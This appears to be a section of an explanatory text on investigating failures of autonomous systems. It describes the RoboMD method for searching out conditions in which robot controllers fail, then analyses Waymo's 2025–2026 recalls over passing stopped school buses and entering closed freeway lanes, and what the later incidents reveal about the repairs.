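### Searching for related triggers

Engineers thought of the mirrored trolley because it resembles foil. To find less obvious triggers, *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to search for conditions in which a robot's controller fails. The method works with any controller because it needs only a record of the controller's successes and failures.

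The search takes place in an embedding of 512 numbers, built from camera images and short written descriptions. The researchers first ran the controller under a limited set of changes, such as different lighting, table colours and objects. They then trained the embedding to bring runs with the same outcome together and push runs with different outcomes apart. Part of the quantity that training minimises is

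$$\sum_{i,j}\begin{cases}d_{ij} & \text{same outcome}\\ \max(0,\,m-d_{ij}) & \text{different outcomes}\end{cases}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between runs $i$ and $j$. Two runs with different outcomes add a penalty only if they are closer than the margin $m$.

The second network learns by reinforcement to move through this space toward failures. It earns a reward when the closest known run is a failure, and the reward is smaller if that run is far away. A penalty keeps it from proposing the same change repeatedly. Since no robot moves during the search, trying a condition takes almost no time or computation.

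Sagar and colleagues report that their method found up to 23 per cent more distinct weaknesses than general-purpose AI models did. They also tested it on 500 pairs of conditions for simulated tasks, with one condition in each pair leading to success and the other to failure. The method ranked the failure condition as riskier in 81 per cent of pairs on average. The best general-purpose model did so in 54 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

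The results on new conditions matter more to an investigator, but they are weaker. The search network's accuracy on 21 changes absent from its training ranged from 61 to 80 per cent across four simulated tasks. On a real arm, the researchers report one ranking of four objects, one of them new, and the order was right. The network's suggestions are therefore leads for the next set of reruns. They also depend on the first set of changes, which people chose. If nobody included any kind of glare, the search may be unable to get from a dim lamp to a mirrored trolley.

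The researchers also used the highest-ranked failures to repair a controller that lifts an object:

| Additional training | Accuracy | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | none |
| Failures chosen by RoboMD | 92.8% | 1.3 GB |
| Comparison set of failures | 85.5% | 9.0 GB |

The improvement over the original controller is large, but the comparison with the larger set is harder to interpret because Sagar and colleagues describe that set as all the known failures in one place and as randomly selected failures in another. The result also comes from one simulated task, and the repaired controller still failed about 7 per cent of the time. An investigator using the method would have to count zone exits instead of failed tasks, because a robot can hit somebody and still complete its task.

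### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights and then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to two parts of its software. An existing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

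If Waymo is right, the trigger involved nothing unfamiliar, since school buses are common and the feature had caused no known trouble before the release. The fault would then have come from a change to one part of the software that disrupted another, which tests on unrelated tasks should catch. Waymo does not explain in the filing why its tests missed it, and the space for describing the cause is blank.

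The first event that Waymo linked to the fault happened on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that on the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed new software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

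In the meantime, Waymo could have limited the hours its cars drove. The Austin school district asked it to keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). That would have prevented the cars from passing stopped school buses at those times, whatever the cause, but it would have cut about eight hours of service a day. The district repeated the request in January, so Waymo had apparently not agreed. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the November software had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Even if that's true, the repair could still be incomplete, since human drivers often pass stopped buses.

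Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that the new software was in place. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because some cars did not receive the software until 17 November. By mid-January the count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. One of the later cases followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

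On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

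Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and notes that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. The district's figures allow a rough estimate. At least 14 of the Austin passings happened by 5 November 2025. If NHTSA counted them all, and most of the incidents it counted came after the remedy, then there were at least 15 more.

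Even so, most incidents can come after a repair that helped a lot, if the period after it is much longer. Suppose there were 20 passings in the eight weeks before the repair was complete and 24 in the next 36 school weeks. Most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 73 per cent. A growing fleet or closer attention from school districts could also raise the later count. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

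Waymo's reply is some evidence of improvement. The rule of three also works for events over time, so no citations in about 20 school weeks puts an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 a week, on the citation rate. The 12 citations in the autumn of 2025 came at about 1.7 a week. But Bot Mutiny could not check the claim, and citations are an incomplete count, since the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one. If passings did stop in March, a change made after the November software may be the reason, because that software had already been running for months.

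### What recurrence reveals about the diagnosis

The later passings rule out the claim that the November software removed every cause of the behaviour. They do not establish that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong. At least four explanations are possible, and investigators with the logs could tell them apart:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis was wrong | In the original events, the car drove on even when a rerun prevented it from concluding that it was in the way |
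| The diagnosis was right but the repair was incomplete | In the later events, the car again set off because it concluded that it was blocking a priority vehicle |
| A different cause produced the same behaviour | In the later events, something else released the car, such as a remote assistant's answer |
| A later update undid the repair | In a rerun of a later event, the November software waits and the newer software drives on |

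The January case with the remote assistant fits the third explanation, but other passings may not, so investigators should classify each passing before they judge the repair as a whole.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

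Waymo said that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Repairing the first fault, where a car recognises a closed lane but enters it anyway, means changing the car's priorities, while repairing the second means improving its perception. Waymo did both, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

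The entries resumed in the autumn, and Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Those three were probably the cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the Burlingame entries when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department also cited a car that had tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle slowing traffic.

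Waymo filed the new recall, 26E086, on the same day as the one about the hidden police officer. It reported no collisions or injuries. According to The Straits Times' report on Waymo's 20 November announcement, the company had halted its freeway service nationwide and was still working on a remedy.

The June remedy clearly did not prevent all entries, but the public accounts do not establish which half of the diagnosis was inadequate. The autumn cars may have failed to recognise the closures, or they may have recognised them but given something else priority. The closures may also have been of a new kind that the engineers had not considered. Rerunning the incidents with the closure correctly labelled in the software's input would help, because if the car still enters, its priorities are at fault.

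In both the spring entries and the school-bus passings, by Waymo's account, a rule meant to prevent one kind of trouble could override a rule that should have prevented another. The fourth step of CAST would be to find out whether Waymo has a general weakness in how it tests such conflicts. Two filings are too few to establish that, but if Waymo repaired each conflict only after it appeared on the road, any others would remain.

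Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause, so it is the safest measure until Waymo has the right diagnosis. Deciding when to lift it is harder. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, and cars that meet the same closure with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so the number of independent trials is closer to the number of different closures than to the number of cars or miles. After 300 different closures without an entry, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent per closure. If the fleet met 100 new closures a night, that could still mean one failure a night.
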